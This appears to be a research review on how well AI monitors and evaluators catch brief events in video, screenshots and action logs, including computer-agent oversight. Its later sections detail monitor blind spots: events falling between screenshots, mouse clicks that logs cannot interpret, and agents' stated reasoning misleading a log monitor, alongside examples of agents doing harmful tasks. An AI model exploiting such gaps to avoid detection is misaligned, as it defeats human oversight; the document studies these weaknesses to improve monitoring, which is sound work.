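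Evidence from other recent models is mixed. In *CodingVBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol judged ten pairs of videos, each with one version in which the action froze. It was right about both videos in two pairs when given one frame and in nine when given eight. The extra frames helped, but a frozen action is far easier to notice than a half-second event. *LabInstruct* (2026) used two models to score AI-generated videos of lab procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 22.6 at 2 fps to 35.2 at 8 fps, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. The effect of a higher frame rate evidently still depends on the model, although a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

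### From answering questions to monitoring

Monitoring is harder than answering Moment-Video's questions in one important way, because nobody tells the monitor which event to look for. A question about how many shots a player fired already implies that there were shots. A monitor may have to check for a long list of possible harms in a recording that contains none of them.

The benchmark's 79 questions on flawed AI-generated clips may come closest to this open-ended search. The example question Liu and colleagues print is whether anything in the clip violates the real world, and why. GPT-5.4 got 6% of these questions right at 1 fps and 23% at 8 fps. Seed-2.0-Pro got 46%, and people got 67%.

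However, a monitor usually doesn't have to count events or describe them exactly. Seed-2.0-Pro scored 50.4% on questions about whether something happened or changed, compared with 31.1% on counting. In the example above, the basketball stops bouncing and then springs back up. Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported that the ball's markings kept changing. Their answers were marked wrong, but a monitor that flagged the clip for that reason would still have sent it to a human reviewer. Benchmark accuracy could therefore underestimate how often a model would raise a useful flag.

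Recognition also varies with the type of event. The 34 models averaged 46% on lightning but only 9% on scenes of daily life. A monitor might likewise recognize a muzzle flash much more reliably than a hand slipping something into a pocket. On screen recordings, which matter most for monitoring computer agents, GPT-5.4 scored 24% at 1 fps and 34% at 8 fps, while people scored 83%. In one of those recordings, GPT-5.4 misidentified the link the user clicked to reach the next page.

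None of these scores measures false alarms on ordinary footage. If a developer makes a monitor more sensitive to catch more brief events, it will probably also flag more harmless ones, and Moment-Video can't show how many.

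## Video benchmarks that can be solved without watching the video

A shortcut is a way to answer a benchmark question without using the ability it is meant to test. Moment-Video's annotators screened their questions for shortcuts, but GPT-5.4 still got 23% right when the frames it was given showed nothing relevant. Many other video benchmarks are far easier to answer through shortcuts. If a model can score well without seeing the event a question asks about, its score can't be used to tell whether a monitor built on that model misses brief events.

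### Single frames in 2022

Researchers first noticed the problem in action recognition, where a model can guess "diving" because there is a pool in the picture. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model could do harder tasks, such as answering questions about a video, from a single frame. Earlier studies had used a random or central frame, but that frame may be blurred or show nothing useful, so they built the atemporal probe, a small model that learns to pick a good frame.

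The probe takes a few random frames from the video in shuffled order. CLIP, an existing model that matches images with text, converts each frame and each possible answer into a list of numbers. A small network compares the frames with the question and selects one frame, using no information about when the frames occurred. The probe chooses the answer whose numbers best match those of the selected frame.

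| Benchmark | Guessing | One unselected frame | Atemporal probe | Best video model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC | 20% | 84.8% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| How2QA | 25% | 50.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| NExT-QA | 20% | 43.7% | 49.2% | 50.4% |

The NExT-QA result was the most surprising, because the benchmark was designed to test understanding of causes and the order of events. The probe scored slightly higher than the video model on questions about causes (48.3% against 46.8%) but lower on questions about time (46.7% against 52.1%).

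Buch and colleagues then used several probes to find the NExT-QA questions that one frame could not answer. The probe scored 20.2% on this harder subset, no better than guessing. This is partly because the subset was chosen using the probes' own confidence and agreement. But HGA, a model that also uses motion, scored 44.1% on the same subset, so the questions were answerable with more of the video.

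The probe scored 5 to 15 points higher than an unselected frame. One frame may be enough to answer a question if it is the right one, but a monitor that samples sparsely may not capture that frame.

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model called Singularity on one random frame per video at each training step. At test time, the model received 12 frames, or 32 for longer videos, but no information about their order. "Single-frame" therefore describes the training, and the results are better evidence of whether order matters than of whether one frame is enough. Accuracy generally rose when the model received more frames at test time.

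One of the tests was DiDeMo, in which a model searches a collection for the video that matches a written description. Singularity ranked the right video first 53.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for CLIP4Clip, which trained on 64 frames per video. A version of Singularity that trained on four ordered frames did no better, at 53.1%. Lei and colleagues call this a "static appearance bias", meaning that models can do well on the benchmarks mostly by recognizing objects and scenes.

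They also built a test on which this approach does much worse than using several frames in order. It uses short clips of people handling objects, and the search text describes only the action, such as throwing something in the air and catching it. Singularity ranked a correct clip first for 42.0% of these descriptions, compared with 77.0% for the version with four ordered frames. Chance is 0.6%, so appearance still helped a good deal.

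These comparisons depend on the video models available at the time. A model given a single frame can match a weak video model even if the other frames contain plenty of evidence that the video model fails to use.

### Sorting questions by what they require

Two later audits tried to sort benchmark questions by what a model needs in order to answer them. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven benchmarks and put every question into one of four groups:

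- "LLM-Answerable", if both models were right without the video.
- "Semantic", if both were right with the frames in order and still right after each of two shuffles.
- "Temporal", if at least one model was right with the frames in order but wrong after shuffling.
- "Others", for everything else.

Temporal questions made up between 9% and 23% of each benchmark.

That range is only a rough guide to how many questions need temporal order. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question, both before and after a shuffle, will be right the first time and wrong the second 19% of the time, so some questions probably count as Temporal by luck. But the "Others" group includes questions that neither model could answer, and some of these may well depend on order. This group makes up 47% of the questions on LVBench, a benchmark of long videos.

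Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, asked instead whether it matters which frames a model receives, which is closer to the problem of sparse sampling. They scored every frame by how well it matched the question and the correct answer. Eight small open models then answered each question twice, once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst. For question $i$, the frame selection sensitivity is

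$$\text{FSS}_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}\left(a^{+}_{m,i} - a^{-}_{m,i}\right),$$

where $a^{+}_{m,i}$ is 1 if model $m$ was right with the best frames and 0 if it was wrong, and $a^{-}_{m,i}$ is the same for the worst frames. A question counts as sensitive if the result is above 0.15 or below −0.15, which takes a net change in at least two models. The researchers also excluded questions that at least half of the models got right when shown only a grey picture.

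| Benchmark | Answerable from text (Feng and colleagues) | Temporal (Feng and colleagues) | Sensitive to frame choice (Ok and Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | Not tested | Not tested | 5.5% |
| NExT-QA | 34.8% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| EgoSchema | 26.6% | 9.0% | 19.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 27.2% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Video-MME | 31.1% | 13.7% | 25.6% |
| MLVU | 28.6% | 17.6% | 31.0% |
| LVBench | 9.0% | 22.9% | Not tested |
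| Perception Test | 19.0% | 16.3% | Not tested |

The figure for MVBench is low partly because of the method. To keep the comparison fair, Ok and Lee spread each set of frames over as many different seconds as possible. MVBench clips average about 16 seconds, so both sets usually contain frames from every second and differ only in which moments within each second they show. The 5.5% is therefore closer to the share of questions that depend on something very brief, at least for models this small.

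The sensitive questions include some on which the models did better with the worst-matching frames than with the best-matching ones. Ok and Lee argue that these questions also depend on timing, because human raters thought so and because the best-matching frames can be misleading. Some may be noise. Excluding all of these questions changes the range from 5.5%–31.0% to 4.3%–25.2%. Ok and Lee also stress that sensitivity to the choice of frames is necessary but not sufficient for a question to test temporal reasoning.

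Shortcuts can also change which model looks better. On the 500 questions of EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%, a lead of 20 questions. About 17 of those 20 came from questions that GPT-4o and Gemini could answer without the video. On the 45 Temporal questions, Qwen was behind by about four, which could easily be chance.

### The Video-Index audit

The most thorough audit, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), examined 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that do not require sound, using 300 questions from most of them. Its reference score is the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames, or 128 for some long videos. It then tested other systems with less information. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level of information where one of these systems comes within five points of the reference.

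| Level | Information available | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options, without the question | 17 |
| Text | The question and its options | 13 |
| Pool | Answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | | 38 |

Systems could solve 35 benchmarks without seeing any images. One of them is ExAct, which asks which expert comment fits a video of someone performing a skill. Claude Opus 5 saw only the five comments and picked the right one for 240 of 300 questions (80%), while Gemini scored 69% with the video. In one example, the correct comment was the only one that used the word "participant" instead of "player".

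A break can also mean that a benchmark is too hard for the reference model, Gemini. If Gemini scores close to chance, almost any system will come within five points of it. On LongTimeScope, where guessing gives 17%, Gemini scored 16% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. The benchmark therefore counts as broken at the options level. Yet Claude Opus 5 improved from 28% with 32 frames to 45% with 600, well above the better text-only reader's 34%. Gemini seems to have failed largely because it received too few frames.

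#### What single frames and captions can replace

Among the 78 benchmarks that passed the text-based levels and had complete data, the one-frame score came within five points of the full-video score on only eight. The one-frame score exceeded the better text-only reader's score by a median of 3.3 points. These results limit the older claim that static frames suffice. On NExT-QA, where the atemporal probe had come within about a point of a video model, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46% from text, 72% with one frame and 81% with 32 frames. Stronger video models apparently gain more from the extra frames.

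Still, eight is a lower bound. Song and colleagues used the middle frame of each video, and a frame chosen to suit the question would probably do better. The count also leaves out the 35 benchmarks that could be solved without any picture.

Captions scored within five points of the video on 23 of the 78 benchmarks and beat it on nine. A small model described each of 32 frames in one short sentence, without knowing the question, and Claude Opus 5 read the descriptions in order. The captions lose most visual details but keep the sequence of events, so the result doesn't show that one static image is enough. Claude is also a stronger model than the Gemini model that set the reference score. When the team used Claude as the reference instead, the number of benchmarks that broke at the frame level fell from 27 to 22, and the number that didn't break at any level rose from 38 to 48.

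The number of unbroken benchmarks also depends on the five-point margin. It is 45 with a three-point margin and 19 with an eight-point margin. Some benchmarks were also counted as broken because of tests irrelevant to what they measure. For example, a question about which objects are in a room should still be answerable after the frames are shuffled. When Song and colleagues counted only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark claims to measure, 53 remained unbroken.

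Of the benchmarks released in 2025 or 2026, 34% could be solved without any visual input, compared with 19% of the older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help write many questions, leave clues in the text. Their explanation is plausible, but there are only 26 older benchmarks, so the difference could be due to chance.

#### How much order matters

Across 51 benchmarks, the model kept a median of 96% of its original accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when it was given only a tenth of the video. Most questions in these benchmarks evidently don't require the frames to be in the right order, as Lei and colleagues had found with much weaker models.

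The 96% can be misleading, though, because it includes answers a model would get right by guessing. On TVBench, which tests temporal order, Gemini scored 63% with ordered frames and about 30% with shuffled ones (48% of its original score). The score expected from guessing is 33%, so shuffling removed everything the model had gained from the video. The loss on Vinoground was nearly as large. Benchmarks that isolate order can therefore work well, as TimeBlind also shows. Of the 18 benchmarks that mainly test temporal abilities, ten resisted every level, but six broke when the model saw only the answer options.

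#### When more frames help

Song and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, giving it between 32 and 600 frames. With more frames, accuracy rose by at least five points on 18 of the benchmarks, and on nine it was still rising at 600. The gains were large on TimeScope (64% to 91%), VideoEval-Pro (55% to 76%) and LVBench (57% to 75%), so a few static frames are not enough for these benchmarks.

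But the extra frames mostly reveal things that last for seconds or minutes. In an hour-long video, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost two minutes apart, and 600 are six seconds apart. Even with 600 frames, a half-second event would fall between frames more than nine times out of ten.

There is less evidence that dense sampling raises benchmark scores. The team also ran Qwen3-VL-8B at rates from 0.25 to 2 fps, and the highest rate raised accuracy by a median of only 2.1 points. Accuracy improved clearly more with sharper pictures than with extra frames on 11 of 57 benchmarks, and clearly more with extra frames on three. A better model might have benefited more from the higher frame rate.

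### Benchmarks that resemble monitoring

The audit includes several benchmarks about accidents, unusual events, surveillance footage and screen recordings, which are closer to a monitor's work than questions about films or cooking. The table gives the better text-only reader's score, then Gemini's scores with different numbers of frames.

| Benchmark | Subject | Text only | 1 frame | 8 frames | 32 frames | 128 frames |
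|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAU-Bench | Unusual events | 96% | 95% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| SmartHome-Bench | Home cameras | 63% | 71% | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| iSafetyBench | Industrial safety | 15% | 36% | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| CAViAR | Accidents | 45% | 73% | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| VRU-Accident | Road accidents | 48% | 67% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| ForeSeaQA | Surveillance | 71% | 71% | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| GUI-World | Computer screens | 81% | 83% | 90% | 92% | 91% |

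Guessing gives 50% on SmartHome-Bench, 6% on iSafetyBench, and roughly a quarter to a third on the others.

A model that has never seen the videos scores 96% on VAU-Bench, a test of understanding unusual events in video, so a score of 94% is weak evidence that a model can understand such events by watching them. GUI-World isn't much better as evidence about monitoring computer agents, since a model given only the text scores 81%.

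Going from eight frames to 128 changed no score in the table by more than five points, which is about the margin of error with 300 questions. A monitor with one sixteenth of the frames would therefore do about equally well on these benchmarks. Shuffling the frames also preserved at least 97% of the accuracy on all seven.

Scores on other benchmarks do fall when fewer frames are sampled. VNBench questions are about material inserted into a video, and Gemini's score rose from 41% with eight frames to 74% with 32 and 90% with 128. Developers can check a test before relying on it by rerunning it with far fewer frames. If the score barely changes, the test cannot show whether the original frame rate was high enough.

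### From benchmark scores to monitors

The case against relying on these scores can be set out as follows.

1. On many video benchmarks, a model can score well without seeing any brief events.
2. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore about as likely from a model that misses brief events as from one that catches them.
3. Developers rely on scores like these when they choose or defend a monitor.
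4. So those scores give them no good reason to believe that the monitor catches brief events.

The audits support the claim that a large share of video benchmarks, though not all, can be solved without watching the video. They do not prove that models use these shortcuts, because two systems can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. In Song and colleagues' analysis of Gemini's errors, a text-only reader correctly answered 21% of the questions that Gemini got wrong with the video, so Gemini was evidently not just repeating what it could infer from the text.

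The step from shortcuts to uninformative scores doesn't require models to use them, however. Suppose a share $q$ of a benchmark's questions depend on brief events. A model that catches these events answers those questions with accuracy $a$, while a model that misses them all has to guess, with accuracy $g$. If the models are otherwise equal, their total scores differ by

$$q\,(a - g).$$

With $q$ = 5%, $a$ = 80% and $g$ = 25%, the difference is 2.75 points, well within the margin of error on a sample of 300 questions. The difference shrinks further if clues in the text or the scene raise $g$. A benchmark can resist all five levels of attack and still have $q$ near zero, because its questions may depend on events that last for minutes.

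It is harder to say how much developers rely on these scores. Public benchmarks would matter less to a careful developer, who would test a monitor on footage from the place where it will operate. But that test can have the same weakness if few of its incidents are brief.

None of this shows that a monitor misses brief events. A model that scores well on a flawed test may still be good at the task. Song and colleagues' benchmark shows that current models can get a lot from video when a question requires it. They selected 840 questions that resisted the shortcuts and had Claude Opus 5 check the answers against the frames. On these questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 21% from text alone and 57% with up to 512 frames sampled at 1 fps. GPT-6 Astra scored 19% from text alone and 79% with the videos, which it could inspect using software tools. Human volunteers scored 55%.

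Leading models still miss events in videos, even when they can inspect them with tools. In one question, a person wearing a camera walks through a furniture store for about five minutes, and the model has to count the price tags the person touches after closing a drawer. The correct answer is four, but GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models with such tools all answered one. The models worked from copies of the videos with at most two frames per second, so a very brief touch could fall between frames. The result doesn't show whether this happened or the models failed to recognise the touches.

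Song and colleagues also report that their screening removed 76% of the distinct questions in a much larger collection. That figure isn't good evidence of how common shortcuts are. The screening removed a question if either of two small Qwen models got it right in any of five attempts, including one with 32 frames in the correct order. Five independent guesses at a four-option question would include at least one right answer 76% of the time.

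A monitor usually has no question or answer options, so it cannot use text shortcuts, and its real accuracy may be lower than its benchmark score. It can still use visual shortcuts, which can cause false alarms. For example, a model that recognises diving by the presence of a pool will also flag people standing beside one.

### Harm that one frame can show

One could argue that this matters little for safety, because most real harms may be visible in a single frame. A monitor doesn't need to understand the order of events to spot a fire, a drawn gun or a person lying in the road. If so, a benchmark that rewards recognizing static scenes would measure roughly the right ability.

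The results for accidents and safety give this reply some support. On CAViAR, Gemini with 32 frames scored 33 points higher than the text-only reader, and the middle frame alone provided 28 of those points. The middle frame provided 21 of 27 points on iSafetyBench and 19 of 28 on VRU-Accident. SmartHome-Bench gives the reply less support, with 8 of 15.

However, those clips seem to contain relevant evidence almost throughout. Gemini kept between 88% and 96% of its accuracy on these four benchmarks when given a random tenth of the video. The middle frame of an hour of ordinary security footage would rarely show an accident. Whoever selected the benchmark clip has already done much of the search, whereas a monitor has to find the incident in the full recording.

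The reply also conflates recognising a harm in one frame with having that frame. The atemporal probe used only one frame to answer, but it selected that frame from as many as 16. If a fire burns for ten minutes, almost any sampling rate will capture a suitable frame, and a benchmark of static scenes is a reasonable guide to whether the model will recognise the fire. A blow visible for a third of a second may be just as clear in one good frame, but a monitor that samples once per second has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

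## Judging AI systems from screenshots and recordings

An AI agent that operates a computer usually leaves several records, including a final screen, a screenshot for each action and a log of the actions, whereas a street camera's footage may be the only record of what happened in front of it. A brief event missing from one of the agent's records may appear in another, so computer agents probably offer the strongest support for the view that sparse sampling does little harm.

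### What each record can show

The final screenshot shows only changes that are still in view when the agent stops. It is enough to check whether an agent switched a Mac to dark mode, but other lasting changes may be out of view. For example, it reveals that a file was deleted only if the agent finishes in the folder that held the file. An agent that opens a confidential document, reads it and closes it may leave no visible trace.

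One screenshot per action would catch the open document, since it stays on the screen until the agent takes another action to close it. The coverage formula doesn't apply because the agent's actions, rather than a clock, trigger the screenshots. However, some agents can issue several commands in one step, and the record then leaves out the screens between those commands.

Screenshots taken after an agent's actions are less reliable for recording things that appear and disappear by themselves. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that computer agents typically take a screenshot every three to five seconds. If the gap is four seconds, a two-second notification unrelated to the agent's actions has a 50% chance of appearing in a screenshot. A notification that the agent triggers is either always caught or always missed, depending on how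 long it lasts. Li and Shi's software takes each screenshot two seconds after an action, so it always misses a message that appears immediately and lasts 1.5 seconds, but always catches one that lasts three seconds.

Continuous video closes most of these gaps if the evaluator receives enough of its frames. It still can't show activity that never appears on screen, such as a background program sending a file.

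| Event | Final screen | One screenshot per action | Continuous video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the screen to dark mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent deletes a file, then moves to another window | No | Yes, if the folder is open | Yes, if the folder is open |
| Agent opens a document, then closes it in a later step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification appears briefly and closes itself | Rarely | Depends on timing | Yes, if the frames are close enough |
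| Background program sends a file | No | No | No |
| Someone speaks in an online meeting | No | No | Only with sound |

### Evaluators that see the final screen

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, gave five vision-language models a task description and the final screenshot, and asked them whether an agent had completed the task. The dataset contains 1,260 tasks in 42 built-in Mac applications, such as opening Calendar or finding a free app in the App Store. Three agents attempted the tasks, and people labelled the outcomes. The five models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 73%, depending on the model and the agent.

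Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents succeeded, since an evaluator that always gave the more common verdict would be right at least half the time. Still, when an agent tried again after receiving the evaluator's explanation of what was unfinished, its success rate rose by an average of 27% in relative terms.

Sumyk and Kosovan's *CUAAudit* (2026) tests the same five models on three existing benchmarks, using each benchmark's own success check as the correct answer. Accuracy was 82% to 91% on macOSWorld, 66% to 75% on Windows Agent Arena and 68% to 79% on OSWorld, which uses Linux. The models did much better on this set of Mac tasks than on the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well this kind of evaluator works in general.

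Neither study tested brief events. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that hidden system state, background effects and transient changes may not be visible in one screenshot. They also didn't ask about safety or side effects. If an agent deleted an unrelated folder while completing its task, "done" would still be the right answer. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can presumably read a screenshot better, but they can't recover information it doesn't contain.

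### One screenshot per action

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator called ExeVRM to watch what they call execution video. They made each video by taking one screenshot after each action and joining the screenshots into a clip that plays at one frame per second. A step that took five seconds occupies one second of the clip, so "1 fps" doesn't indicate how often the screen was sampled. ExeVRM receives at most 100 of these frames, and in longer tasks some actions have no screenshot.

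The larger version of ExeVRM correctly judged whether the task succeeded in 84.7% of 789 recordings, about half of which showed successes. ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro scored 80.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 75.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B, ExeVRM's base model, scored 67.7% without the extra training. ExeVRM's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 18% of the failed attempts as successes, a more useful figure for catching bad behaviour than overall accuracy.

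ExeVRM's lead may come partly from how the team made the failure examples. Two of its three data sources consist of successful demonstrations, so the team created failures by pairing recordings with plausible but wrong instructions written by GPT-5.2. ExeVRM was trained on such pairs, presumably unlike the other models. On the one test group drawn from agents' own attempts, ExeVRM scored 82.5%, behind Seed-2.0 Pro (85.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.6%). That group covers only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily change the ranking.

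Song, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that dense video works better than a few screenshots. On Mac and Windows recordings, ExeVRM scored 89.0%, compared with 78.2% for an older method that gave Qwen3-VL-8B the first and last screenshots and a detailed list of actions. But this comparison doesn't show which kind of record is better, because only ExeVRM had special training and the two tests seem to have used different recordings or labels. The published precision and recall imply that about 75% of the attempts were successes in the older method's test, compared with 50% in ExeVRM's. An evaluator that always answered "success" would therefore have scored about 75% on the older method's test, only about three points below that method's score.

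The older methods are easier to compare with each other, since they apparently ran on the same recordings. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.0% on Mac and Windows when given the final screenshot and a short action list, but 51.0% or 63.5%, depending on the method, when given every screenshot and no action list. To fit all the screenshots into memory, the team shrank them from 720p to 360p, which may have made small text unreadable. Training reduces this problem. A version of ExeVRM trained on 360p screenshots scored 81.5%, only about three points below the 720p version.

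The paper mentions transient dialogs among the subtle cues that can determine whether an agent succeeded. But the team did not measure accuracy on them separately, and the clips contain a dialog only if it was still open when the screenshot was taken.

### What happens between the screenshots

Li and Shi come closest to testing brief events on screens, but they tested agents doing tasks, not evaluators judging agents. Their work is still relevant to monitoring because a monitor that reuses the agent's screenshots has the same gaps.

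The software captures the screen about three times a second between the agent's actions and gives the agent up to five extra images per step. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short description of anything new on the screen, which stays in the agent's context after the images are gone. On 100 browser tasks that involve changing or audible content, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at 38 with the usual single screenshot and 82 with this software. GPT-5.4 went from 37 to 57, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21 to 69.

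Ten of the tasks involve transient events, such as a cookie banner that must be accepted before it disappears. Across the five models with detailed results, successes on these tasks rose from 10 of 50 attempts to 34 of 50 with the new software. The extra images may not account for all of the increase, because the software also changed the format of the input and added a list of the buttons and other elements on the page. For Claude, the format alone raised the total from 38 to 57, and adding the raw images raised it only to 58. The images added about ten points when Claude also described them in words.

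The published activity counts suggest that the extra images mattered less for transient events than the scores imply. Claude solved nine of the ten transient tasks, but only six of its steps on them included an extra image, so at least three of its successes came without one. Perhaps an ordinary screenshot showed the banner and the element list helped Claude click on it in time.

Gemini 3 Flash solved 57 tasks with the new format, speech and descriptions, but only 45 when the extra images were added. Li and Shi then tried replacing the images with random noise on 50 visual tasks. Gemini solved 17 with noise, 18 with up to five real images per step, 20 with at most one and 24 with none. They conclude that extra images make Gemini worse at acting on the page whatever the images show, and that the harm doesn't grow with the number of images, though differences this small could be due to chance.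 On the 20 tasks about transient events and live dashboards, most of the drop came before the extra images were added, when the new format alone reduced Gemini's successes from 11 to 2.

Frequent capture can be cheap because computer screens are often still. The software discards a frame if less than 1% of the pixels have changed, and only 28% of Claude's steps produced any extra image. Claude also needed fewer steps, so the cost of 100 tasks fell from $2.72 to $1.35. Five ways of picking the extra frames, including random selection, each led to 56 to 58 successes.

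On a Full HD screen, the 1% rule would ignore any change smaller than about 144 by 144 pixels, which could include a small warning icon. Li and Shi also note that three captures a second will miss events shorter than about 300 milliseconds. But by the coverage formula, that rate would still catch a 100-millisecond event about 30% of the time.

A smaller test with 12 tasks based on more realistic material showed no benefit, since Claude solved 11 with either setup. Nine of the 12 were podcast, meeting and voice tasks, and Claude solved all nine without being able to hear anything, so these tasks evidently had shortcuts. Some used Aesop's fables and facts about programming languages, which a model might well know already.

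### Whether logs and later checks fill the gaps

These gaps might not matter if a log of the agent's actions, or a later look at the computer, would reveal whatever the screenshots missed. This is the most serious challenge to the third premise of the blind-spot argument, that nothing else in the record reveals the harmful action.

Checking the computer's state after a task works well for detecting changes that last and that someone knows to look for. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, built 52 harmful computer tasks and wrote a script for each that does this. For a task about disabling the firewall, the script checks whether the firewall is on, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly the agent turned it off or whether anything appeared on the screen.

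But these scripts work because the researchers knew in advance which harm to check for. Someone supervising an agent on ordinary work has to consider many possible harms, and some of them, such as reading a private document aloud in a meeting, change nothing on the computer. Checking afterward also can't prevent the harm. That may be acceptable for a changed setting, which can be changed back, but not for a leaked password.

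Logs cover more than that because they record every action, not only those with a lasting effect. Tian and colleagues tested four language models as monitors that read logs. The monitors received the user's instruction, the agent's written reasoning, and the commands it typed, but no images. On average across nine agents, they flagged 77% of the harmful tasks, and about 65% when they received only the commands.

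The gap between 77% and 65% probably exaggerates the value of the instruction and the reasoning, because the commands-only test left out tasks that an agent had refused immediately, and those may have been the most blatant. For the three agents that refused at most 2% of the tasks, the average fell only from 74% to 72%. With both versions of the log, the monitors missed about a quarter of these agents' harmful tasks, even though the log contained every command. The full version also included the instruction, which sometimes states the harmful purpose outright.

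In one example, an agent copied a user's pictures into another folder so that someone could upload them later without permission. The monitor saw only the commands and judged the copying harmless, as it would have been in an ordinary backup. The log was complete, but the monitor failed to recognise the harm in what it recorded. The agent's reasoning revealed the purpose in this case, but in another case it led the monitor to mistake deliberate overheating of a processor for a legitimate stress test. Summarising each step and then judging the summaries improved detection by up to 13 percentage points.

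Tian and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for these monitors. A monitor that flagged every command would catch 100% of the harmful tasks, so the 77% isn't directly comparable to the screenshot evaluators' accuracy.

| Study | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025 | Task and final screenshot | 52% to 73% of verdicts correct |
| Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026 | Task and final screenshot | 66% to 91% correct |
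| Song, Zhang and colleagues | Task and one screenshot per action, up to 100 | 84.7% correct |
| Tian and colleagues | Task, commands and reasoning, as text | 77% of harmful tasks flagged |

None of the four measured performance on brief events, and only the last concerns harm. The others are about whether an agent did what it was told.

Logs are also less informative for agents that use a mouse. A typed command usually describes what it does, but one log entry in Li and Shi's examples is a click at position (567, 400). Without a screenshot, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent clicked the "next" arrow of a slideshow or a "delete" button. A screenshot from just before the click would show which, unless a dialog box opened in the meantime and the click landed on that. In that case, neither the log nor the screenshots from before and after the click would show the dialog.

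A log of the agent's actions can also leave out how the computer responded. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that it may be impossible to tell from logs alone whether an agent sent an email correctly. A log entry for running a program doesn't show everything the program did. If the agent writes part of the record itself, its mistakes become part of the evidence. Li and Shi warn that when a model misreads a number on the screen, the wrong number stays in its notes.

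How much a log adds to a video depends on whether both miss the same events. Suppose the sampled frames miss half of all harmful actions and the log monitor misses a third. If these misses are independent, the two together miss a sixth of the actions. If every action the log monitor misses is also absent from the frames, the two together still miss a third. The unexpected dialog suggests that some overlap is likely, but none of these studies measured it.

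The challenge to the premise largely succeeds for typed commands, because the evidence is in the log and the remaining problem is recognising what it means. The challenge is weaker for mouse clicks and for anything the computer does in response. It hardly applies to people on camera, who leave no action log.

### When the verdict depends on the frame rate

Even when the full recording exists, an evaluator model's verdict can depend on how much of it the model receives. The clearest evidence comes from *LabInstruct*, in which eight video generators each attempted 204 lab procedures, such as zeroing a digital scale, and evaluator models scored each video against a checklist. The average score GPT-5.6 Sol gave rose with the frame rate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's hardly changed. People scored the same videos with the same checklists, so we can check whether more frames brought GPT-5.6 Sol closer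 to human judgment.

| GPT-5.6 Sol compared with people | 2 fps | 4 fps | 8 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (people gave 21.4) | 22.6 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Average distance from the human score | 8.8 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| Rank correlation with the human scores | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published scores for the eight generators. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol and the human raters ranked the generators in the same order.

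The ranking improved as the frame rate rose, even though the scores moved further from the human ones. At 2 fps, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the generator LTX 2.3 fourth and Wan 2.2 last, while people ranked Wan 2.2 fourth and LTX 2.3 last. At 8 fps, the model agreed with people on both. With only eight generators, one swap like this changes the correlation a lot. The same three generators ranked highest at every frame rate, so 2 fps would have been enough to identify the leading group.

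The average scores at 2 fps may match closely only because two errors happen to offset each other. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be more lenient than people about what it sees, but with few frames it also misses steps shown in the video. These misses can lower scores sharply, because a required step counts as not done if the evaluator can't tell whether it happened, and a video with two or more missing critical steps scores zero. Wan 3.0's average rose from 24.9 at 2 fps to 48.9 at 8 fps for the same videos.

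For safety, by contrast, a video fails only if the evaluator detects a violation, such as a spill or a broken container, and a point that it can't judge counts as a pass. A missing frame can therefore make the same video look both less complete and safer. Most monitors presumably work like the safety check, since they raise a flag only when they detect something wrong.

At 4 fps, GPT-5.6 Sol found safety violations in about 6.5% of the videos, and people found them in about 16%, so the model caught at most about 40% of the videos that people flagged. The researchers didn't report safety results at other frame rates, so it isn't clear how many of the missed violations fell between frames and how many appeared in the frames but weren't recognised.

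The stability of Gemini 3.7 Flash's average is no sign of accuracy, as it was well above the human one at all three rates.

### Robot footage

For robots, the evidence on frame rates is less direct. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts at tasks such as picking up objects and assembling parts, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. Models that accept video received the clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

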